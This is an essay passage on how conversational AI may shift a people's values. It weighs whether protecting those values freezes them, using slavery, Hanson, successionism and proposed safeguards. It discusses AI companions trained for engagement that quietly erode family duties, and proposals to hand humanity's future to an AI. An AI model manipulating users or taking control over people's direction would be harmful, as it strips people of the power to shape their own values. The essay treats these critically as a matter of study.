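Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They used AI to list the concepts in each conversation, then arranged millions of these in a tree that branches from broad categories into specific concepts. To measure how diverse users' messages were, they took pairs of concepts from the messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. The smaller these branches usually are, the less diverse the messages. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

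If the loop exists, diversity should start falling faster when a model trained on newer human data replaces an old one. On the main measure, this happened at all three version changes with data. Other measures mostly agreed for two changes and gave mixed results for the third. Among the heaviest users, tracked individually, all six versions of the analysis suggested a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

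Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, and they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version may be better at certain tasks, so people use it for those tasks more often. More fundamentally, the measure tracks what people talk about, not what they believe. People could discuss only elder care and disagree about it, or discuss many subjects and agree on all of them.

### From individual shifts to a changed culture

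Whether small shifts among a billion users would transform a culture depends heavily on how much of each shift lasts until the next conversation. Suppose a daily conversation moves someone 0.4 points towards personal focus, and a fixed fraction of any shift remains the next day. If nothing remains, she never moves more than 0.4 points. If half remains, she levels off at 0.8 points, and if nine tenths remains, she levels off at 4, which is most of the questionnaire's range. Rahman and colleagues found almost nothing left within the hour, while Teng and colleagues found a full effect after two weeks, so current evidence is compatible with anything from no accumulation to a great deal. Real people might also get used to a chatbot's influence or start to resist it.

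Such experiments would miss some changes in a culture. A trial with adults would miss history (c), for example. People also influence one another, and a man who has never used a chatbot may adopt a view from his wife, who has. If an experiment compared the two, it would find no difference, and the chatbot would appear to have had no effect. Also, a decline after contact need not be due to contact, as South Korea shows.

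No study so far has followed whole communities for years and compared them with similar communities that have less contact with digital minds. For the eldercare case, researchers could take 48 towns and randomly assign each of four arrangements to half of them, with a separate draw for each: digital minds that take part in local debates, digital companions, digital tutors in schools, and free care by machines. Every year, they would ask 500 people in each town whether children must house their parents, why they think so, and how often they see their own parents. The answers should differ depending on which of the four histories is true.

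| History | Whose answers change | What people say | What might bring the old answer back |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Open debate | Adults of all ages in towns with the debates | They can give reasons for the new view and state the case for the old one | Better arguments or new facts |
| (b) Companions | Adults in towns with companions, less so if companions are not trained to hold attention | Parents are tiresome, and few can say why the duty is mistaken | Some time without the companion |
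| (c) Tutors | Pupils in towns with digital tutors, but not their parents | Many pupils can't explain what the duty was | Lessons about the duty, for some pupils |
| (d) Free care | Adults in towns with free care, whether or not they talk to machines | Parents must still be safe and well looked after | The prospect of losing the care |

To test the prediction about companions, researchers should give half the towns that get them a version not trained for engagement. They should compare towns, not heavy and light users, because people who already find their parents difficult may be the most eager to buy companions.

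If people in the same town resemble one another only slightly more than strangers do (an intraclass correlation of 0.02), a trial of this size could reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points. In the eldercare case, belief in the duty fell by an average of two points a year, so a single cause acting at a steady pace would be detectable in about three years. History (c) would take longer to affect the adult figures because the pupils have to grow up first, so the researchers should survey pupils too. They could also use the surveys to ask whether people mind what is happening, which would test Sahoo's prediction that objections will fade.

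Such a trial would be difficult to run. Towns share newspapers and relatives, so influence would spread between them and make the differences look smaller than they are. Researchers should not take care away from old people to see what their children do, but they could ask families what they would do if the machines broke down. Parents may also refuse to let a lottery choose their children's teachers. A more realistic study would compare regions that adopt digital tutors or companions years apart, though the early adopters may have had different values to begin with. Both studies would require a survey of the communities before the machines arrive, because researchers cannot collect a baseline afterwards.

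## Does protecting a people's values freeze them?

Suppose a trial of this kind found that companions and tutors had weakened the duty to house parents, while public debate had changed it very little. The people might then restrict the companions or put the duty back into school lessons. The freezing objection is that a people that protects its value trajectory in this way also stops its values from improving. This objection is serious because many moral changes people now admire looked like corruption to the previous generation.

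### A people protected in 1700

In 1700, English colonists in Virginia held thousands of Africans in slavery, and few free people in Europe's empires objected. If the colonists had had a right to shield their values from outside influence, and had used it effectively, their descendants might have kept slaves much longer than they did. Patten notes that a culture defined by illiberal values must either keep them or disappear. Many planters regarded slavery as the basis of their way of life, so protecting their culture, as they understood it, would have meant protecting slavery.

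In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gives a general reason to expect such results. He calls the despotism of custom "the standing hindrance to human advancement". He thought that people who follow a custom only because it is the custom don't exercise their judgement, and that whole peoples could stop advancing as a result. He claimed that China had stood still for thousands of years and that only foreigners could improve it further. The claim misrepresents China's history, and Mill made it after a career in the East India Company. But a people living among digital minds might still be in the position he imagined, with a fault in its values that only outsiders could see.

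Defenders of protection can reply that collective self-determination gives a people control over how its values change, without guaranteeing any particular value. Enslaved people lived in Virginia but had no say in its laws, and their masters had the unchecked power that non-domination rules out. A right that gave everyone there a share in the decision would have threatened slavery from the start. Some colonists had also already criticized slavery. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against it in 1688, and the Boston judge Samuel Sewall published a pamphlet against it in 1700.

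The objection also depends on when the protection begins, because shielding a people from change can keep out a new evil as well as preserve an old one. Slavery in Virginia was still fairly new in 1700, and the colony had made it hereditary through the mother only in 1662. If someone had protected the values of ordinary English people in 1600, the colonists might never have built a slave society.

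Mill did not think a backward custom always entitles outsiders to interfere. He detested Mormon polygamy in Utah, but denied that any community has a right to force another to be civilised (though he thought despotism could be legitimate for peoples he called barbarians). He would have left the Mormons alone as long as dissatisfied members could leave and the people who suffered under the custom had not asked outsiders for help. Slavery fails the first condition, since enslaved people are by definition not free to leave, and many of them sought help wherever they could find it.

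These replies do not remove the difficulty. The slaveholders would have exercised any right that Virginia held in 1700, because they controlled its institutions. Their successors used procedure to defend slavery. From 1836 to 1844, the United States House of Representatives set aside antislavery petitions without debating them. Foreign force also sometimes curbed the slave trade. Brazil banned the import of slaves in 1831 but enforced the ban seriously only after British warships entered its ports in 1850 to seize slave ships. A defender of protection should therefore accept that the right is not absolute. Outsiders may have good reason to help the people a practice harms most when their society's institutions shut them out.

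In the eldercare case, a judge would ask what power the daughters-in-law have. If they can vote, speak and refuse the work, a rule that keeps digital minds out of the debate deprives them of an ally, but they can still argue for themselves. If only the fathers decide whom the family may listen to, their society is much closer to Virginia in 1700.

### Which version of a culture?

Jeremy Waldron objects that preserving a culture usually means picking one version of it and insisting that it continue, whatever is happening around it. Communities "do not come ready-packaged", he writes in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*, and their allegiances include ancient hatreds of neighbours as well as old traditions. The chosen version will itself be the product of trade, migration and borrowing, which protection would restrict.

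A people that wanted to protect the duty to house parents would have to say which version of the duty it meant. In one period the duty might have required the eldest son's wife to nurse his parents until they died, and in another only that relatives live in the same street. Members had probably always disagreed about what it required. A law that fixed one answer would settle the disagreement in favour of whoever drafted it.

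Metcalfe (2000) takes the argument further in *Are Cultural Rights Human Rights?*, treating culture as a single, very mixed stock of ideas and practices in which separate cultures play a much smaller part than their defenders think. He agrees that people need culture to live autonomously, but thinks their interest is in having worthwhile goals and options, wherever these come from. On this view, a people would have no special complaint if digital minds replaced its traditions with something richer. But someone who agreed with Metcalfe would still have reason to worry if a few AI companies supplied most of the world's culture, because the range of options could shrink even while each person seemed to have plenty of choices.

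Another objection, from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is that nobody can conserve a culture the way biologists conserve a species. Unlike a species, which survives if enough of its members breed, a culture survives only if each generation finds it convincing, so its members must be free to reject it. A state that guaranteed a culture's survival would take that freedom away. Habermas was answering Charles Taylor, who had defended Quebec's efforts to ensure that future generations would include a French-speaking community.

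Traditions can, however, change a great deal from within. Habermas (2004) describes in *Religious Tolerance* how religions in modern Europe gave up violence and the claim to organise the whole of life, and accepted that membership is voluntary. For this to be more than a truce, believers had to find reasons in their own faith to respect the equal rights of people outside it. That often meant revising attitudes that interpretations of scripture had long supported, such as the prejudice against homosexuality.

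Both objections count heavily against protecting a list of values, but much less against protecting the institutions through which a people passes on and revises its values. Quebec, for example, has required most children to attend French-language schools since it adopted the Charter of the French Language in 1977. This restricts families' choices, which is a reasonable objection to it, but it has not frozen Quebec's values. In 2014, Quebec became the first Canadian province to pass a law allowing doctors to help dying patients end their lives, which would have been unthinkable in the Catholic Quebec of 1950.

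Habermas's argument even supports some protection, since a person can accept or reject a tradition only if she has encountered it. In history (c), the young could do neither with the duty to house parents, because their digital tutors never mentioned it. Lessons about the duty would have given them that choice, as long as the lessons also covered the arguments against it.

In *Tribalism and the Myth of the Framework*, Waldron applies the philosopher Karl Popper's criticism of nostalgia for tribal life to modern cultural politics. Popper thought that once peoples know how other societies live and have started to criticise their own customs, trying to recover their old unquestioning attachment is futile and inauthentic. He seems right about the attachment, since after contact with digital minds nobody could go back to housing a father simply because everyone does. But people could still decide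 to do it for reasons they had examined, and that seems no less authentic than following a custom without thinking about it.

### Obstruction as a harm in itself

Ammann worries that AI systems could obstruct legitimate changes in people's values as well as cause illegitimate ones, and she argues that obstruction can also be morally wrong. If a society arbitrarily stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change what they care about, she argues, most of us would call it authoritarian, because it would subject people to arbitrary power and prevent them from shaping their own lives. She also argues that the freedom to change one's values passes some well-known philosophical tests. Someone who wants this freedom for herself should want it for others, and someone designing a society without knowing her own place in it would include it. Drawing on Mill, she adds that people have often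 been wrong about what is valuable, so they should act on their best current view but keep the ability to change their minds.

If the people in the eldercare case had banned digital minds from the public debate in history (a), they might therefore have wronged someone as well as missed an improvement. A tired daughter-in-law who would have heard and used a good argument would have a complaint against whoever kept it from her.

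Ammann also explains how obstruction can happen without a ban, building on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse". What we value directs our attention, so a person who values her health notices food and exercise. When we express a value as an explicit measure, our attention narrows to what the measure covers. A school that judges pupils by their average grade pays less attention to curiosity or civic duty, which the grade captures badly. People normally correct a poor first statement of what they care about by noticing what it leaves out. But a narrow measure makes them less likely to notice the omissions, so the poor statement persists.

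AI systems could strengthen this effect. A person reading job applications may realize while reading that the firm has been looking for the wrong kind of candidate. If a system ranks the applications by the firm's existing criteria, it will apply those criteria more consistently, but nobody will notice that they are wrong. Ammann also imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant works from what he already values, or tries to make him more predictable, he is unlikely to find anything he doesn't yet know he could love.

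This is a problem for a people that protects its values by writing them down. Suppose a government measured its success in protecting filial duty by the share of old people who live with a child. Officials would work to raise that share, and digital advisers would urge families to keep it high. A lonely woman living with a family that resented her would count as a success, and fewer people would look for evidence to the contrary.

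But the same mechanism is also a reply to the freezing objection, because contact with digital minds can itself slow change. If millions of people had assistants like George's, they might keep much the same tastes for decades. A system that serves people's initial values can lock those values in, and a chatbot that learns from its users can repeat their own opinions back to them more confidently. Something similar happened in colonial Africa, where British officials often wrote down flexible customs and then had courts enforce the written version.

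A people's values may therefore stop changing even if nothing protects them. Some protections, such as those against a single system advising everyone, might even be necessary for change. Ammann does not conclude that people should avoid explicit values, since grades and other measures make comparison possible. She also hopes machines might one day help people develop their values, though she thinks the more pressing danger is the exploitation of how easily those values can be changed.

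### Hanson's question about descendants

In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, the economist Robin Hanson asks why people hold digital minds to a stricter standard than their human descendants. People do little to control their human descendants' culture beyond teaching them when they are young. Once grown, each generation is free to change its culture, and its influence eventually overwhelms that of earlier generations. Yet many people are horrified by the idea of giving digital descendants similar freedom. They want to keep digital minds servile and stop digital cultures from diverging from human culture, which Hanson says "looks a lot like slavery".

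When a reader asked Hanson about a being who wanted only to clean houses for almost nothing, he replied that such work need not be slavery. He said his main criterion is whether digital minds are allowed to evolve their own culture. This reverses the example of 1700, because the people guarding their values could be the masters.

This argument comes from a worry that Hanson calls cultural drift. He thinks the dominant world culture has too little variety, and faces too little selection pressure, for harmful changes to die out. He expects world population to start falling within decades, which would bring a long pause in innovation. Small, insular and fertile groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) would then eclipse the present culture in a few centuries. He says these groups have long doubled in size every two decades. At that rate, a group grows about a thousandfold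 in 200 years.

Hanson wants the present culture to reform itself, for example through futarchy, a form of government in which betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve an agreed goal. But he thinks such reforms are unlikely to succeed and puts more hope in digital minds. Their numbers could grow quickly in a competitive economy, so cultures that worked well would displace those that worked badly. He thinks neither bio-humans, as he calls us, nor digital minds kept on "short leashes" beside us can thrive on our present cultural path. On this view, a human people that protected its values from digital minds would let its culture keep drifting.

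Hanson also thinks that fear of digital minds rests on a mistake about rivalry. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he imagines someone who wants to forbid people to leave Earth because space is much bigger, so its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might kill everyone at home. He says it may make sense to take sides once Earth and space people both exist, but until then nobody has a general evolutionary reason to be hostile to one kind of descendant and not another. He made a related point in a response reproduced in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, writing that such concerns depend little on how artificial our descendants will be.

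Hanson presses his opponents to name the change they fear. In one exchange in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a woman called Katja suggests that AIs might just want to make a profit, and Hanson answers that people already want that. Katja doesn't mind if her tastes change, such as her enjoyment of broccoli, but she doesn't want to lose her underlying wish to have food she enjoys. This distinction is reasonable but harder to apply to a duty to one's parents, which some people regard as a custom and others as fundamental.

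Many people who worry about powerful AI would agree with part of what Hanson says. They would gladly take the welfare of digital minds seriously, and don't care whether a mind runs on silicon. A people's right to shape its own values also doesn't include a right to shape everyone else's, so human peoples could keep control of their own schools while digital minds developed cultures that humans found baffling. But Hanson expects digital cultures to dominate the world quickly. He points out that industry did not exterminate traditional farmers, but those farmers now have little influence over the world's direction, and their children often leave.

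Ordinary descendants differ from the digital minds in history (b) or (c) in how they came by their values. Parents spend nearly twenty years raising a child before she goes her own way, so on the social lineage account, a people that lets its grown children change its culture is still directing that culture. That is much less true when a company's companions or tutors shape the children. Hanson would answer that digital minds are also our descendants, since humans will make and teach them. That may be true of some, but a mind that a company has trained to hold people's attention has had little upbringing from those people.

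Power matters too. One reply to Hanson's 2012 comment points out that human generations don't typically have both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. If they did, people would be far more anxious about their children's values. One of Hanson's readers imagined showing the modern world to a Stone Age hunter-gatherer, who would find most of it incomprehensible but would still recognise families, love and beauty. A future full of clean, empty houses would mean nothing to him. Hanson replied that the range of values human minds can produce seems terrifying enough already. That is a fair point about human values, but it doesn't make the range of possible machine values any smaller.

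Hanson's own examples also give some support to protection. The groups he expects to inherit the Earth are insular, so by his standard of success, limiting outside influence has served them well. He also blames drift partly on a lack of cultural variety. If many peoples kept control over how their children were raised, the world would probably have more variety than if everyone talked to the same few digital minds. Hanson could accept this and still insist that failing cultures must be allowed to fail.

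Hanson's argument is weakest as an account of improvement. An adaptive culture is one that survives and spreads, and slave societies did both for centuries. When a reader asked why life at bare subsistence in a highly adaptive culture would be better than a comfortable life in a less adaptive one, Hanson said nobody knows how to stay just a bit maladaptive. If he is right, humans have a serious practical problem, but it doesn't follow that the values that survive and spread are good. Someone who opposes protecting a people's values because it would have preserved slavery therefore can't take much comfort from Hanson's alternative.

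### Replacing people with something better

By 2026, some people in the AI industry had gone further than Hanson. These AI successionists believe AI is humanity's rightful heir, and that people should hand over the world to it even if humans die out. Sigal Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "worthy successor", in New York the previous September, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Its organiser, Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether the flame should pass to something that could carry it further. He thought it silly to try to preserve the species as it is. A researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that humans need not survive, because AI systems have learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

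This is the freezing objection applied to the whole species. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that many people who want to leave present humanity behind reject separate AI heirs and want to become posthuman themselves, for instance by uploading their minds to computers. Torres regards this as another kind of support for human extinction. The difference still matters to a judge interested in lineage, because a people that slowly transformed itself would have a stronger claim to have directed the change than one that was replaced.

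*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) suggests why successionist views might spread whether or not they are sound. People who build a technology they think could be disastrous feel a conflict, and successionism relieves it by letting them see themselves as heroes on the right side of history. This is psychologically plausible, but it doesn't show that successionism is false. Humans also have a motive to believe that nothing could replace them, since that belief is just as comforting.

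The philosopher G. A. Cohen gives a more direct answer in his essay "Rescuing Conservatism". Though a socialist, he defended a bias towards keeping existing valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. He distinguished between caring about the value in a thing and caring about the thing itself. If only the amount of value mattered, a museum should destroy a fine painting to get a slightly finer one. Most people who love a painting don't see it that way. Cohen also wrote that he had used the same eraser for decades and would not have exchanged it for a better one.

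In Faggella's torch metaphor, people are containers for something else that is valuable. Cohen would say that we can value people, and their ways of life, as the particular things they are. Samuel similarly writes that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

Cohen wanted to conserve only what has intrinsic value, and he thought injustice has none, so his conservatism does not protect slavery. It also allows improvement, since a large enough gain can outweigh the bias toward existing value. In the eldercare case, a three-generation household might be worth keeping even if separate homes would make everyone slightly happier, but a daughter-in-law's unpaid work would not be worth keeping if she had no choice about doing it.

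Cohen's argument, however, defends the content of a culture, while the reply to the slavery example relied on protecting only people's power to decide. The two are compatible if the members themselves weigh Cohen's argument. He gives them a reason to vote to keep the household, but he doesn't give an official a reason to overrule them if they vote against it.

Samuel wants a humanism that allows humanity to change. She finds the usual alternative to successionism insufficient because it locates value in the fixed traits of humans as they are now, and allows technology to cure diseases but not to augment people. Her example is Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which calls on people to "remain profoundly human". But our species has always changed, and agriculture reshaped our jaws. A better humanism would have to help people decide which changes to accept and which to refuse. The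 principle that value is always value to someone rules out replacing people for the sake of the universe. It offers less guidance on changes that people live through, because they may value different things before and after.

A milder proposal, known as handover, would keep humans alive but let AI direct their future. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco's AI circles consider this one of the better outcomes. She reads the writer Scott Alexander as favouring a version in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, and asks where most of humanity would get to consent. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) says Teslo puts support for handover at 30–40% of the AI safety community.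 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had just denied that he or his company supports it. Williams thinks his writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest otherwise, and notes that the public strongly dislikes the idea.

People's values might change rapidly after a handover, and might improve, but the handover would permanently settle who decides. The fear that protection would have preserved the errors of 1700 also applies to a handover, because there might be no one left who could correct a flaw in the AI's initial values. Supporters can reply that a well-aligned AI would look for its own mistakes and listen to people who pointed them out. It might well do so, but people would have no remedy if it stopped.

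### When power over the process protects the content

The distinction between who decides and what they decide is harder to maintain in practice than in theory. *Cultural Dissent* lists groups whose members dispute what the group stands for, including Pueblo Indians who denounce their tribal leaders' rules as sexist. One such dispute reached the US Supreme Court in 1978. The Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to those of women who did. Julia Martinez, whose husband was Navajo, sued on behalf of her children. The Court held that federal courts could not hear her case. This left the matter to the Pueblo's own institutions, and the rule remained in force for decades.

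The Court protected only the Pueblo's power to decide, but in practice this also protected the rule, because the people who benefited from the rule had more influence over whether to change it. The alternative, though, was to let judges decide who belonged to the Pueblo, when those judges served a state that had spent generations trying to assimilate Indigenous peoples. Either choice would have caused harm, and calling the Court's decision procedural doesn't reduce the harm to Martinez's children.

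Habermas describes a similar danger for democracies that defend themselves against people who would use political freedom to abolish it. The state's agencies decide who counts as an enemy, and they may suspect people who are in fact radical defenders of democracy. He thinks a democracy can partly avoid this by tolerating civil disobedience that is non-violent and appeals to the constitution's own principles. A people that guarded against manipulation by digital minds would face the same danger. If a daughter-in-law repeated an argument she had first heard from a machine, her husband's parents might find it convenient to call it manipulation.

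A people may also freely choose to stay as it is, because a right to direct one's values has to include a right to keep them unchanged. Suppose everyone in the eldercare case, including the daughters-in-law, had heard the arguments, debated them for years and voted to keep the duty. An objector who still called the people frozen would really be complaining that it had reached the wrong answer.

But a choice of this kind also affects people who never made it. Young Amish people decide as adults whether to be baptised, and most choose to join, so the community arguably renews its consent with each generation. In 1972, though, the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, and a young person with eight years of school will find it harder to leave. Mill's condition that dissatisfied members can leave protects them only if they could make a life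 elsewhere. A generation that chooses not to change therefore owes its children enough education to choose differently.

### What each side has to concede

Those who favour protection have to accept that it will let some peoples keep bad values for longer, and that particular people will suffer as a result. If a daughter-in-law spends ten more years nursing her husband's parents, knowing that her people made its own decision doesn't make up for those years. A people's right over its own values also doesn't settle whether she has a duty to nurse them. If protection covers the power to decide, the fathers must defend the duty on its merits, and they may lose. Nor does the right entitle a human people to keep digital minds servile, if those minds matter morally.

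Critics of protection have to concede that a change in values is not always an improvement, and that what they admire about abolition depended on people who could argue, organise and refuse. They may still think, as Mill did, that outsiders sometimes see what a people cannot. That is a good reason to let digital minds speak in history (a), where others can answer them, but not to leave the companions in history (b) unchecked, because those companions would have weakened a just duty as easily as an unjust one.

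## Designing protections that leave room for change

The people in the eldercare case need a way to check the companions in history (b) that doesn't also help the fathers silence their daughters-in-law. Kymlicka addressed a similar problem among human groups by distinguishing external protections from internal restrictions. External protections limit what outsiders can do to a group, for instance by guaranteeing it seats in parliament or stopping wealthier neighbours from buying up its land. Internal restrictions limit what the group's members can do, such as criticising its customs or leaving its religion. Kymlicka defends many external protections and rejects most internal restrictions. He also rejects protections that let one group dominate another, as apartheid did in South Africa.

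### Whom a rule restricts

A rule can restrict both outsiders and members of a group. If an Indigenous people holds its land in common so that outsiders can't buy it, individual members can't mortgage it either, which Kymlicka accepts as a side effect. Similarly, a ban on training digital companions to hold people's attention mainly restricts the companies, but it also removes a product that a lonely widower might have wanted. By contrast, a rule that forbade a daughter-in-law to discuss her marriage with a digital adviser would directly restrict her.

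Slaveholders also claimed to be protecting themselves from outsiders. In 1835 a mob in Charleston, South Carolina, seized antislavery pamphlets from the post office and burned them. The pamphlets came from the North, so a ban on them might have passed for an external protection. But keeping them out also stopped Southerners from reading the case against slavery and helped keep enslaved people under their masters' control. Kymlicka's distinction would have left room for abolition only if the person applying it asked whom the ban harmed as well as where the pamphlets came from.

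If digital minds are members of the people, keeping them out of the debate in history (a) is an internal restriction. Regulating the companies in history (b) is easier to defend, but Kymlicka's distinction between internal restrictions and external protections doesn't show which regulations would work.

### Limits on persuasion and on permanent choices

Bostrom and Shulman suggest several protections. People might deal with extremely persuasive AI only through special interfaces, or with the help of a "guardian AI" that assesses what other systems tell them. Societies might restrict the strongest persuaders until more precise defences exist. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest higher standards for informed consent, and norms, laws and technical standards that discourage exploitative or manipulative dealings between AIs and humans. They compare limits on the speech of superhuman AIs to campaign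 finance laws, which may restrict the speech of billionaires.

The effect of a law against extreme persuasion depends heavily on how it defines the term. *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's 1852 antislavery novel, sold about 300,000 copies in the United States in its first year and appealed largely to readers' feelings. A limit based on how many minds a speaker changes would have restricted the novel, while a limit on abilities that no human has would not have applied to Stowe or Frederick Douglass.

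None of this would reliably have stopped history (b), because the companions hardly argued for anything. A guardian AI checking for manipulation would have seen a companion listening patiently. Stronger consent rules would require sellers to warn buyers about effects on family life, but in the early years nobody would have known of any. Rules against exploitative design would come closer to preventing it, provided they covered training for engagement. If the guardians reported few attempts at manipulation while companion users grew steadily more impatient with their parents than other people did, that would suggest the safeguards were missing the problem.

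Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially changes that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. In history (b), millions of households lost that will without anyone making a permanent choice. They bought companions they could have returned, then gradually stopped wanting to return them. A people could adapt the advice by putting an end date on each permission to sell companions, so that continuing sales would require a new decision.

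Another proposed safeguard for digital minds is to let a saved earlier copy of a mind observe the effects of a later modification, then approve or veto it. Humans can't save copies of themselves, but a people could pay a group of volunteers to live without digital companions and report every few years on how their neighbours had changed. The volunteers should be able to force a public debate but not to veto a change, since a group preserved from Virginia in 1700 would probably have vetoed the abolition of slavery.

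### More time to reflect

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection" before humanity settles its future. MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) describes it as a stable state in which people are safe from calamity and debate what the most flourishing society would be. He now treats it as one version of "viatopia", his word for a halfway stage from which a society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody can yet describe that future. His provisional list of conditions includes keeping many futures possible, helping people to reflect on their values, and arranging debate so that better arguments win over time. He also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. That stability would also make any flaws in the arrangements harder to correct.

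In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai (2026) objects that people need more than time. He thinks they are bad at philosophy and don't realise it, much of their morality is a status game, and flattery or plausible arguments easily mislead them. He wants a long process of fixing these flaws before anyone builds extremely powerful AI, though he admits it might fail. He also fears that people could end it early out of overconfidence.

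Ord, replying in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, largely agrees and sees the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He places the reflection before superintelligence, hopes it would last thousands of years, and would be wary of giving it a formal structure because that might trap it. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a different worry, prompted by MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, about how the plan might go wrong in practice. Ord says that he and MacAskill never proposed banning all new technology in the meantime, only delaying radical steps such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy.

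On Ord's account, abolition could have gone ahead, since a legislature can in principle repeal a law against slavery. But people who benefit from an injustice often ask for more time to think. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1834, it made most of the people it freed keep working for their former masters as "apprentices". This system ended only in 1838, and the delay was irreversible for anyone who died before then.

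The long reflection would probably not have prevented history (b) either, because a companion is not a radical technology in Ord's sense and each purchase was reversible. The people would then have spent their centuries of reflection with companions. One warning sign would be a long period in which nobody reversed an earlier decision or reopened a settled question.

### Leaving the competition to machines

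In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to protect reflection without halting everything else. He distinguished deliberation, in which people work out what they want and settle their disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Competition pushes people to adopt whatever ideas spread best. If two rivals, Alice and Bob, each had an AI system that reliably served them, the systems could compete on their behalf and keep them safe. Alice and Bob could then think and talk at their own pace, and later decide how to use what their systems had gained.

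Christiano doesn't expect a clean separation between learning and manipulation, because persuasion can involve either. Alice and Bob need to learn from each other, but any conversation also gives each of them a chance to manipulate the other. They could agree early on to avoid certain kinds of manipulation, or deliberate separately for a long time, though one of them might turn hostile in the meantime. Their bargaining would also depend on which of them was winning.

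Competition is also useful because it puts communities at a disadvantage when their habits of thought lead them badly wrong. Christiano would keep some safe forms of it, such as countries competing to be good places to live. Wei Dai replied that people might never have learned to deliberate well without competitive pressure, and that their standards could drift once it was gone. He guessed that more than half of the future's potential value would be lost to bad deliberation, while Christiano guessed about a fifth.

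Of the proposals so far, this one is the most accurate about what went wrong in history (b). Competition between companies for people's attention changed what people thought they owed their parents. A rule in Christiano's spirit would still let companies compete on the price and reliability of companions, but not on how many hours people spent with them. If public opinion kept moving towards whatever was most profitable for the companies, the separation would have failed.

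Abolition is a harder case for such protections. A scheme that kept everyone's possessions safe while they deliberated would have protected American slaveholders in 1850, because the law counted enslaved people as possessions. It would also have ruled out the war that ended American slavery. Christiano accepts that any version would help some people at others' expense. A fair version would have to free enslaved people before deliberation began.

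### An index of human influence

The proposals so far depend on someone noticing that things are going wrong. Sahoo would have governments measure human influence over culture with an index made up of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Index}=w_p\pi_p+w_s\pi_s+w_r\pi_r+w_d\pi_d$$

Citizens' assemblies set the weights, which add up to 1. In an invented example, a country gives each score a weight of one quarter. In the second year, companions become popular, and a new law puts human editors in charge of more of the country's recommendation systems.

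| Score | What it measures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Production, $\pi_p$ | Share of people's attention that goes to human-made works | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Selection, $\pi_s$ | Share of decisions about what people see that humans meaningfully oversee | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Participation, $\pi_r$ | Share of social time that people spend with other people | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Diversity, $\pi_d$ | Variety of AI-made culture, relative to human-made culture | 0.80 | 0.80 |
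| Index | Average of the four | 0.75 | 0.75 |

People now spend 30% of their social time with machines, up from 10%, but the index has not changed. Even without the new editors, the index would have fallen only to 0.70.

Sahoo avoids this problem by having regulators look at each score separately. If any score falls by more than a set number of points within twelve months, the regulators must hold a review and the companies must justify their systems. With a ten-point limit, the fall in participation is large enough to trigger a review. But history (b) took thirty years, and if participation fell by one point a year, from 0.90 to 0.60, the twelve-month rule would never trigger one. Sahoo also provides for fixed warning levels, and a level of 0.75 would be reached about halfway through this decline.

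The diversity score is also flawed because it can rise when human culture becomes less varied. It divides the variety of AI-made culture by the variety of human-made culture, measuring both with Shannon entropy, which is higher when there are more categories and they are more evenly represented. Suppose people write equally in four languages while AI systems write equally in two. The entropies are 2 and 1, so the score is 0.5. If people then give up the two languages the AI systems don't use, the score rises to 1, although the AI systems haven't changed and the country has lost half its languages. Sahoo acknowledges that the human baseline may shrink and says assemblies would then have to adjust the minimum score.

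A high index also does not show whether values have improved. In Virginia in 1700, humans wrote all the songs, decided what to print and talked only to one another. Three of the scores would have been 1, so abolition would not have raised them, and there was no AI-made culture for the fourth to measure. The index cannot distinguish history (a) from history (b) either, because an hour of arguing with a digital mind about parents lowers participation as much as an hour of being soothed by one.

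### Assemblies with binding powers

Sahoo leaves judgements about values to the assemblies. Members would be chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for Indigenous communities, linguistic minorities and other marginalised groups, and would have help from independent advisers. An assembly for each type of cultural AI would meet in 18-month cycles and issue mandates that regulators must build into their standards. Courts could review the mandates for violations of basic rights. Because 18 months is slow compared with AI development, companies could not launch a new type of system until an assembly had reviewed it.

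In Sahoo's example of a companion platform, an assembly might raise concerns about the erosion of support between generations. Regulators could then limit designs that exploit loneliness and make the company show that its product was not displacing families and friends. This would have had a better chance than the other proposals of stopping history (b), but only if the members had thought of ageing parents before the companions went on sale. If they hadn't, they would have had another chance in the next cycle.

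In 1700, guaranteed places would have given enslaved people a voice, and courts could have struck down mandates that kept them in slavery. But a society that offered both protections would already have conceded much of what abolitionists were fighting for. An assembly of free Virginians could have used the same power of approval to refuse any new medium that carried antislavery arguments.

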